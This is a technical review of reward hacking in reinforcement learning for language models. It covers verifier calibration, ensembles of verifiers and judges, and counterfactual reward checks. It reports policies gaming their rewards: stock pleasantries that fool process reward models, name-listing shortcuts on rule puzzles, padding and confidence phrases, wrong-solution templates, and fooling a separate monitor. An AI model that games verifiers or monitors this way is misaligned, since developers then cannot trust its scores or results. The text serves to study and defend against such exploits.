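Choosing the highest-scored attempt tests only the top of the verifier's ranking. In reinforcement learning, every score affects the update, so the scores of mediocre and poor attempts matter too. Verifier B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones.

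Further tests confirmed that little can be inferred about a verifier's calibration from how well it selects attempts. When Shum and colleagues varied the mix of successful and failed examples in the verifier's training data, the share of bugs fixed by the chosen attempts stayed between 60.2% and 62.0% for one agent, while expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.080 to 0.349.

Poor calibration is one possible reason for Verifier B's failure, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. B also had a lower AUC, meaning it was worse at ranking attempts. Both verifiers learned from 20,000 examples, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several sources and agents, while B's had four failures for every success and came from one source. The AUC pools attempts at all 500 tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty.

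Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee an unbiased policy update, meaning the same update on average as the true results would give. Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that it does, but the verifier that gives every output 0.4 when 40% succeed is a counterexample. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its average update is zero, while an update based on true results would raise the success rate. Calibration requires only that outputs with a given score succeed at the rate that score predicts. An unbiased update also requires that, among outputs with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction in which each output pushes the policy, and an exploit breaks that condition.

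In a later comparison, a policy trained with a poorly calibrated verifier solved 21.0% of tasks on a multilingual software benchmark, compared with 33.0% for a policy trained with the final SWE-RM verifier. But the poorly calibrated verifier had learned from only 5,000 examples, and the final one from about 100,000. Adding the SWE-RM score to the test results worked best, with 54.8% of the main benchmark's tasks solved, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

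### Calibrated judges inside feedback loops

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout a GRPO run. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, using a 26-billion-parameter judge that returns the probability that an answer is right. They fitted the judge's calibration on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept that calibration fixed. For comparison, they trained a second policy with an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model and calibrated the same way. Neither judge had access to the reference answers.

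| Reward | ECE on the policy's outputs | Brier score | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision model's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign of exploitation. Its calibration error was about half the ordinary judge's, but the policy trained with it was only 1.3 points more accurate than the one trained with the ordinary judge, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. One reason may be that in 57% of groups the answers were all right or all wrong, which left few differences for the judges to detect. The decision model also ranked answers better, so even a clear difference in accuracy wouldn't have shown that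 calibration caused it.

Calibration was worse on hard problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the decision model's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were right. The policy reached 74.1% on the test problems, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the calibration on about 100 labelled hard answers. Refitting with 100 labels lowered ECE on fixed sets of science and programming answers, but they did not test it in the hard-problem training run. The evidence comes from a company testing its own model, with one random seed per reward. The 100 training steps may also be too few for an exploit to appear, since the switch to pleasantries in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came at step 270.

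The trainer in these runs did not divide by the group standard deviation, so the size of the calibrated scores could affect the updates. The results may not carry over to ordinary GRPO.

*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) reports a smaller test that adjusted an agent's choice among 11 strategies without training any model. In the standard version, a judge picked the better of two responses, and the strategy's weight rose by 8% after a win and fell by 4% after a loss. In the calibrated version, the judge gave a probability, and the weight changed in proportion to how far that probability was from 50%. About 31% of the judgments fell between 40% and 60%, so they had almost no effect.

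Liu measured *preference coupling*, or how much strategies learned on one kind of task distort the agent's choices on another. Coupling fell by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other. When the standard version used equal steps for wins and losses, the reductions were only 14% and 21%, which means that much of the larger effect came from the unequal steps. The calibrated version also added to the weights instead of multiplying them, which made a confident judgment count far more. Starting from equal weights, a win adds about 0.007 in the standard version and up to 0.08 in the calibrated one. Liu did not measure task success, used only five random seeds, and names different models in the abstract and the set-up description. The study therefore gives little reason to expect calibration to prevent verifier exploitation.

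Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train the verifier itself. The verifier compares two solutions, rates each from 0 to 10, and receives a higher reward when its ratings match the true results. The reward formula maps these ratings to probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so the best rating for a solution with a 70% chance of being right is 7.5 rather than 7. The verifier helped models choose among answers and revise them, often with less computation. Garg and colleagues did not use it as a reward for training another policy.

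## Using disagreement among verifiers

An exploit relies on a particular flaw in a verifier, so it may fail on a verifier without that flaw. For example, a stock phrase that raises a language-model judge's score has no effect on a test suite. In a *disagreement ensemble*, several verifiers score the same output, and a wide spread of scores triggers a warning or a penalty. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the answers that the verifiers disagreed on were wrong. But comparing verifiers can't reveal a flaw that they all share.

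### Combining the scores

Suppose verifiers A, B and C score three outputs for the same task. The exploit fools A and B. C scores the correct answer lower than A and B do because the answer has an unusual style. The highest value under each rule is in bold.

| Output | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | **0.83** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
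| Correct answer, unusual style | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Incomplete answer, ordinary style | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.62** | 0.62 |

The mean selects the exploit because two very high scores outweigh one low one. The minimum rules out the exploit but selects the incomplete answer, because a single low score is enough to rule out the correct one. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises the exploit most and ranks the correct answer first.

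Under a unanimity rule, an output receives a reward of 1 if every verifier scores it above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.55, the correct answer and the incomplete answer receive 1 and the exploit receives 0. With a threshold of 0.7, all three receive 0, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

The remaining option is to send an output to an oracle when the standard deviation of its verifier scores is above 0.1. The oracle then checks the exploit and the correct answer, giving the exploit 0 and the correct answer 1. The correct answer now has the highest score, but the incomplete answer keeps its 0.62 because the verifiers agree on it.

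GRPO's normalisation can undo these penalties, as it can undo recalibration. In a group of four failures, an exploit that the minimum rule cuts to 0.25 still gets an advantage of +1.73 if the others score 0.20. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) criticises GRPO's normalisation for ignoring how reliable each score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes shrinking the reward wherever ensemble members or human annotators disagree. In GRPO, it would be better to shrink the advantage after normalisation. Halving the exploit's advantage would reduce it to +0.87.

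These rules also assume that all the verifiers measure the same thing. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. Suppose a careful solution is correct 60% of the time but never short, and a bare guess is always short but never correct. If the two rewards are added, the careful solution averages 0.6 and the guess gets 1.0. They proved, for a simplified model of GRPO, that the policy ends up favouring the easier reward under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is satisfied.

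That proof doesn't apply to a unanimity rule, which gives nothing for satisfying only one reward, but such a rule would also give nothing for a correct long answer. The paper proposes a gated reward, which rewards correctness on its own but brevity only when the answer is correct. With Qwen3-4B, the gated reward gave a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the sum of the rewards, and answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

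### How many verifiers an ensemble is worth

Suppose there are $K$ verifiers whose errors all have variance $v$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$ (unrelated to the error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$). The variance of their average error is $v(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$. With $n$ independent verifiers it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of verifiers:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

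If nine verifiers are worth two, then $1+8\rho = 4.5$ and $\rho$ is about 0.44.

| Correlation | 3 verifiers | 5 verifiers | 9 verifiers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.44, going from five verifiers to nine raises the effective number of independent verifiers by only 0.2, and adding more can never raise it above 2.3.

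Shared errors matter even more when an output must pass every verifier. If three verifiers each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, 0.1% of wrong outputs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) pass all three. If they all accept the same wrong outputs, the share is 10%.

The 0.1% figure applies to outputs written without any pressure to pass. If each verifier has its own phrase that gets wrong answers accepted, the policy can learn to put all three phrases into every answer. A low average correlation can also hide a small shared flaw. Suppose two verifiers each accept 100 of 1,000 wrong outputs, and 20 of those are the same. The correlation is only 0.11, so the pair is equivalent to 1.8 independent verifiers. But if the policy learns to write outputs like those 20, both verifiers will accept them, and the second adds nothing.

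*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a matching result for training against an average of $n$ reward models. The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from one training procedure and that the policy fully optimises the reward under a KL penalty. As $n$ grows, the expected true reward approaches what a policy would get if trained on the procedure's average reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Quadrupling the ensemble therefore halves this gap, which comes from the models' independent errors. But if the procedure tends to produce models that overrate long answers, a larger ensemble only makes the policy more reliably learn to write long answers.

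### Early reward-model ensembles

Researchers first tested ensembles on learned models of human preference. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large "gold" model stands in for human judges. They trained five small reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement.

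When the ensemble chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when both were trained on flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean of its members' scores, but not when it used the minimum or the variance penalty. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the remaining decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered the final score. Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did worse.

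The multiple has to suit the scale of the scores. Coste and colleagues' best setting for choosing among answers was 0.5 times the variance. In the example above, that setting would still pick the exploit, by 0.81 to 0.79, because variances are tiny when scores lie between 0 and 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

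The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but their scores diverged on the outputs that optimisation favoured. When one model scored an output highest among several, models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Fine-tuning with a new seed evidently preserves much of what a model learned in pretraining, including whatever causes these errors.

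Ensembles brought modest practical gains. When the largest reward models were used to choose summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the untrained policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained models. In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger evaluator fell most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. The rules for combining scores differed little in performance, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

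Some exploits earned high scores from every model in the ensemble, even when the models were pretrained separately. In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which reduced the chance of error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved so far from the training data that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agreed, so a penalty on disagreement did not discourage these exploits.

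The two studies probably reached different results because they used different labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results, and the added label errors were random. Human preference data can contain a slight bias toward length or copying, and every ensemble member trained on it will learn that bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that scores from different reward models may not be comparable. Preference training determines only the difference between two responses' scores, so each model can shift all its scores for a given prompt by any constant. If one model scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 2, the minimum always comes from the second model and the first has no influence. To solve this, they added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. Verifiers of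 different kinds need a common scale for the same reason.

### Correlated judges

More recent ensembles use general-purpose language models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error when it differed from the human majority.

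The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number 1.99. Majority voting also brought little benefit:

| Task | Nine-judge majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
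| Sentence relations, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. Even so, more sophisticated ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent judges would have achieved, excluding one method that was too unstable to rely on.

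Disagreement was still informative. On the first dataset, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But sending every disputed item to an oracle would have meant sending 681 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of the 319 unanimous verdicts would still have been wrong. Nine judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never be unanimously wrong.

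Many of these items are ambiguous, which might explain some of the shared errors, but the effective number was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove shared errors statistically. It assumes that judges' scores reflect both true quality and hidden factors, such as length, that affect many judges at once. It uses the correlations among the scores to separate these hidden factors from direct links between particular judges. It then assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality and weights the judges accordingly, without any labelled answers.

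On one set of model responses, CARE's average error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting, the largest improvement in the study, and about 9% lower than that of simply averaging the scores. CARE also resisted some known tricks. Majority voting accepted 67.4% of wrong answers that consisted of the words "Thought process:", while CARE accepted none. CARE was less effective against "Step by step", accepting 39.2% of these answers compared with 57.1% for majority voting.

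The assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality could fail badly during training. If the policy uses an exploit in many answers and all the judges overrate it, that exploit may become the strongest factor, and CARE would reward it. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to help identify the right factor, but the developer would need to refresh that set as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi note that neither this method nor the weighted voting methods had been tested in reinforcement learning.

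### An ensemble inside reinforcement learning

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble as the reward for a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics and asked four evaluators whether each answer was correct. One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others were frozen models from three other developers. The reward was the evaluators' average log-probability of answering "Yes".

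The reward curve was smoother than when the policy was the only evaluator, but accuracy still rose at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging logarithms already gives extra weight to a low score. If three evaluators give 0.99 and one gives 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.75, but the logarithmic mean is equivalent to a probability of 0.31. One low score could therefore have cut the reward sharply, which suggests that the evaluators shared the error. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test using the minimum score or penalizing spread, so a stricter rule might have done better.

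Choudhury's PRMs for household tasks also failed together. In both cases, the verifiers relied on similar evidence. The PRMs relied on games played by one policy, and Rentschler and Roberts' evaluators all judged the same solution without a reference answer.

Adding a little outside information worked better than adding evaluators. In a run where the policy was the only evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, which largely prevented the collapse. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. In a self-grading study that Gupta and Joshi describe, trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. This supports sending selected outputs to an oracle, though disagreement among verifiers is only one way to select them.

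### Choosing the members

Using verifiers from different model families is sensible but not sufficient. In Kohli's study, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

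Verifiers are more likely to fail separately if they use different evidence. For a programming task, one verifier could run the tests, another could compare the program's behaviour with a reference on new inputs, and a language model could check the code for stored answers. An exploit would then have to pass all three checks. Verifiers can also use different methods. Rule checkers and model judges tend to err in opposite directions, and even two PRMs can have opposite weaknesses. Sampling the same judge several times, as Dash and colleagues did, reduces random variation in its verdicts but doesn't remove its blind spots.

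A developer can compare candidate verifiers by scoring the same deliberately bad outputs with each one and recording which outputs it accepts. Suppose verifiers A and B each accept 10 of 100 bad outputs, and C accepts 15. If A and B accept eight of the same outputs but A and C have only one in common, C is the better partner for A when both must accept an output, even though C makes more mistakes than B. The developer should also examine any bad output that every candidate accepts, because even one is enough for an exploit if the policy can reproduce it.

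### What agreement can hide

An ensemble with a fixed combination rule is in effect one verifier, so by the proof in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the training record can't reveal errors that all the ensemble's members make. In the paper's digit-rewriting task, three more checkers that read only the last two digits would have agreed with the original on every answer, right or wrong.

A falling spread is therefore hard to interpret, since the policy may be improving or may have found an error the members share. Penalising spread makes it less useful as a warning, because the policy learns to write outputs on which the members agree. In Coste and colleagues' runs with flipped labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy was optimised against their mean score, but rose by only about 20% when variance was penalised. The gold scores showed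 that this smaller rise mostly reflected a real reduction in exploitation, which could not have been established from the spread alone.

For this reason, at least one verifier should score outputs only for monitoring, without contributing to the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel had this role. The monitor should differ from the training verifiers as much as possible. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less exploitation when they evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used a general language model that was not trained on those data.

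A monitor can also be fooled even if its score is not part of the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that, after training against reasoning judges, also fooled the separate gold judge and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. If a developer keeps choosing checkpoints or settings by the monitor's score, the choices will begin to favour those that benefit from the monitor's errors.

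The direct check is to send the oracle a random sample of the outputs that every verifier accepts, along with the disputed ones. If none of 60 sampled outputs that every verifier accepted is wrong, the true share of wrong outputs in that group is probably below 5%. As with any test of a verifier during training, the sample has to come from the current policy.

### Costs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that ensembles require developers to train and run several reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this computation by putting three scoring layers on one shared model. In reinforcement learning, this design reached a true reward similar to that of three separate models. However, the layers share nearly everything else, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such ensemble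 members will tend to make the same errors.

Requiring all verifiers to accept an output allows a simpler way to save compute, because an output that one verifier rejects needs no further checks. With three verifiers, if the one that uses the least compute goes first and accepts 300 of 1,000 outputs, the other two need to score only those 300, for a total of 1,600 scores instead of 3,000.

Strict rules also reject more correct outputs. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors, and each accepts 10% of incorrect outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones.

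| Rule | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Youden's index $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.73 |

Unanimity is worse than a single verifier as measured by $J$. It may still be the better choice if exploitation is the main danger, because false acceptances that the policy can trigger usually do more harm than random rejections.

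The rejections may not be random, however. Verifiers are likely to disagree about a correct but unfamiliar proof, or about a working program in an unusual style. Suppose a group of four outputs has one ordinary correct answer, one unusual correct answer that one verifier rejects, and two wrong answers. Requiring unanimous approval gives the ordinary answer an advantage of +1.73 and the unusual one −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. If every task has an ordinary solution, the policy's outputs become less varied, but it can still succeed. On a task that only an unusual approach can solve, every output gets zero reward and the policy learns nothing. Sending disputed outputs to an oracle avoids both problems, provided the oracle can recognise a good answer in an unfamiliar form.

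## Testing rewards with counterfactual changes

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its verifiers make, but a *counterfactual reward check* sometimes can. The developer changes an output or a task in a known way and tests whether the reward changes as it should. Changes that don't affect the output's quality, such as rewording it or renaming the objects in the task, should not change the reward. Changes that make the output worse, such as adding a false step or pairing it with another task's question, should lower the reward. The developer can run this check without knowing how good the original output was, as long as they know whether the change made it worse.

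### Running the check

1. Take outputs from the latest checkpoint that the verifier scores highly, and some high-scoring outputs from an early checkpoint.
2. Make one edit to a copy of each output.
3. Confirm that the edit did what was meant. A reworded solution must make the same claims as before, and a false step must really be false.
4. Score the originals and the edited copies with the same verifier and settings.
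5. Compare the average change for current outputs with the average change for early ones.

Unlike probe outputs written before training, the current outputs contain whatever the policy has learned so far. The early outputs serve as a control, because rewording can lower a score simply by making the text less familiar to the verifier. They should have high scores too, since an output that scores 0.2 has little room to fall. Here are invented average scores:

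| Edit | Early outputs | Current outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Reworded | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| One false step added | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Attached to another question | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Rewording lowers the average score of the early outputs by 0.02 and that of the current ones by 0.25, so roughly 0.23 of the current score probably depends on wording that the policy has learned to use. Introducing a false step lowers the early score by 0.45 but the current one by only 0.05, so errors hardly affect the verifier's score for the kind of text the policy now writes. If a verifier returns only 1 or 0, the developer can count how many verdicts change.

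Each edit can expose only some exploits:

| Exploit | Edit that should expose it |
|---|---|
| A stock phrase that raises the score | Reword the output without the phrase |
| One true but empty sentence | Attach it to another question |
| Padding with restatements | Delete the restatements |
| A program that returns stored answers | Run it on different inputs |

Rewording wouldn't expose the empty sentence, because the new version would be just as empty and just as free of errors.

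### Edits to fixed solutions

Tiwari and colleagues applied both tests to two PRMs with 7 billion parameters each. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, and Qwen's looks for the first error. GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, and the researchers recorded the average change in score:

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
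| Rewording | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Another problem's question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An invented assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question at all | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely affected either PRM's scores, as should be the case, but the PRMs penalised damaged reasoning unevenly. Skywork's PRM barely penalised invented assumptions, while Qwen's penalised many of them heavily and missed others. The results for swapped questions are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its text and charts show Skywork's PRM typically lowering the score by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changing it, which doesn't match the averages above. In both versions of the results, at least one PRM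 often gave high scores to solutions to a different problem.

Some of the missed errors may come from faulty edits. In one example, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers were both greater than 20. If the rest of the solution never uses that assumption, the solution is hardly worse and a small drop in score is reasonable. GPT-4o also checked whether each edit had worked, and people reviewed only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5. A failed attempt to damage a solution would normally leave its score about the same, so nobody would have reviewed it.

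Tiwari and colleagues treat score changes below 0.1 as a sign of robustness, but changes that small can matter in training. If four answers would all score 0.50 and a favoured phrase raises one to 0.53, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as if it were the only correct one. A verifier that passes a style test on fixed solutions can therefore still push the policy towards a particular style during training.

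### The same PRMs as rewards

In their training runs on the 2024 competition problems, Tiwari and colleagues used a PRM from each of these two families as the only reward. Scores rose above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%. Under Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

Under Qwen's PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward was the lowest score of any step, and this sentence contains no mathematical claim that could be wrong. Other PRMs rewarded pleasantries and safe opening steps under the same minimum rule. Pairing the sentence with a different question would expose the exploit, because the sentence fits every question equally well. Tiwari and colleagues also found that text optimised to fool a PRM could greatly raise the smaller Skywork model's scores on flawed solutions,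 but it had much less effect on the two larger PRMs.

To find out what Skywork's PRM had been rewarding, they had the trained policy solve the 2025 problems from the same competition, which it had not trained on, and reworded its solutions. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, original wording | 0.641 |

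Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43% of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 0.226, or 57%, remained after rewording.

They call the part of the reward that survives rewording the "content component", but it isn't evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems never exceeded 4%, so most of the rewarded solutions there were wrong. Rewording keeps a solution's claims, method and order of steps, so if the policy had learned to add impressive but irrelevant algebra, the reward for that algebra would survive. A developer could test this by deleting the algebra, or by adding false steps to the reworded solutions, and checking whether the score falls.

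The 43% is also uncertain because the comparison lacks reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording had lowered their rewards by 0.02, which was the average drop for the larger Skywork PRM, the share due to style would be (0.169 − 0.02)/0.395, or 38%. The estimate is good evidence that a substantial part of the reward came from wording, but it comes from one policy and one PRM, and the exact share could easily differ in another run.

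### Renaming the objects in a task

Editing the task is sometimes easier than editing the output. In the rule-finding puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a model sees descriptions of trains going east or west and must give a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker also accepts a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east".

The paper's remedy is *isomorphic verification*. The checker gives every train and car a new name, keeps all their properties, and runs the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that uses the old names fails because they no longer exist. An output that passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one is therefore a shortcut. Finding it requires no access to the model's parameters or reasoning.

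The researchers gave 1,000 of these puzzles to a range of models, mostly from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo-3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models | 0 |

Most of the shortcuts appeared on the harder puzzles. Some were plain lists, and others were lists worded as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". A person skimming the outputs could easily miss the lists worded as rules, but these fail the renaming test as reliably as the plain ones.

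The paper attributes shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because no model trained without it produced any. This comparison can't establish the cause by itself, since the GPT models' training methods are only presumed and two OLMo models with such training produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3, produced 13 shortcuts.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the renaming check. They scored both copies out of 10 with each check. For the copy rewarded by the ordinary checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary checker's score kept rising while the renaming check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. For the other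 copy, the gap stayed near zero.

That experiment shows that a counterfactual check can both reveal an exploit and remove the incentive for it. However, the gap measures only exploits that depend on names. If each eastbound train happened to have a unique combination of colours and lengths, a policy could list those combinations instead of the names, and its output would pass both checks without expressing the general pattern. Testing the rule on new trains would catch some of these outputs. The experiment had one run per checker and covered only train puzzles.

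### Padding, reordering and confident phrases

Some edits to the steps of a mathematical solution leave its answer unchanged. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made three such edits to solutions of school and competition problems. A solution might have three steps: *a* = 2 × 3 = 6, then *b* = 5 − 1 = 4, then *a* + *b* = 10.

- *Step inflation* adds restatements, such as a reminder that *a* is now defined.
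- *Reordering* swaps steps that don't depend on each other, here the calculations of *a* and *b*.
- *Confidence phrases* put words such as "clearly" or "by definition" before each step.

The test set had 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. The researchers measured how strongly each PRM's score correlated with correctness before and after an edit. They also counted the solutions whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value, which they call the inflation rate.

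| PRM | Correlation before | After added steps | After reordering | Inflation: added steps | Inflation: reordering | Inflation: confidence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
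| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Added steps did the most harm to the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs, while reordering did the most harm to Math-Shepherd and Skywork. RLHFlow's scores correlated so weakly with correctness that edits could hardly lower the correlation, which made the scores look stable. Adding neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.01, so its much larger drop came from the restatements and not just from extra text.

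The inflation rate needs careful interpretation because it counts a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 but not one from 0.92 to 1.00, even though the second gives the policy a larger absolute gain.

With Math-Shepherd, step inflation lowered the average score by 0.027 and still made the score a worse guide to correctness. The arithmetic of averaging explains how both can happen. Shihab and colleagues scored every solution by the mean of its step scores. Adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ to a solution of $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$ changes the total by

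$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

Suppose a good four-step solution averages 0.9 and a bad one averages 0.4. Padding each with two restatements that score 0.6 lowers the good solution's average to 0.80 and raises the bad one's to 0.47, narrowing the gap from 0.50 to 0.33. Padding therefore raises the average only for solutions that score below the restatements, so the incentive to pad would be strongest on tasks the policy can't solve.

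Padding doesn't raise the reward under the minimum rule, so the 47.6% inflation rate for Qwen's PRM has little bearing on runs that use that rule, including Tiwari and colleagues' run with the same PRM. Shihab and colleagues also trained no policy on these rewards, so their results show which edits would raise the reward but not which of them a policy would find.

### Searching for harmful edits that pay

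A more demanding test is to search for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. Such an edit rewards the policy for abandoning a correct answer. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) automates this search. It sorts edits into a grid of 25 cells, with five kinds of edit at five sizes, and keeps the most damaging one found in each. This *quality-diversity search* is meant to find many different exploits, whereas an ordinary search might return variations on one.

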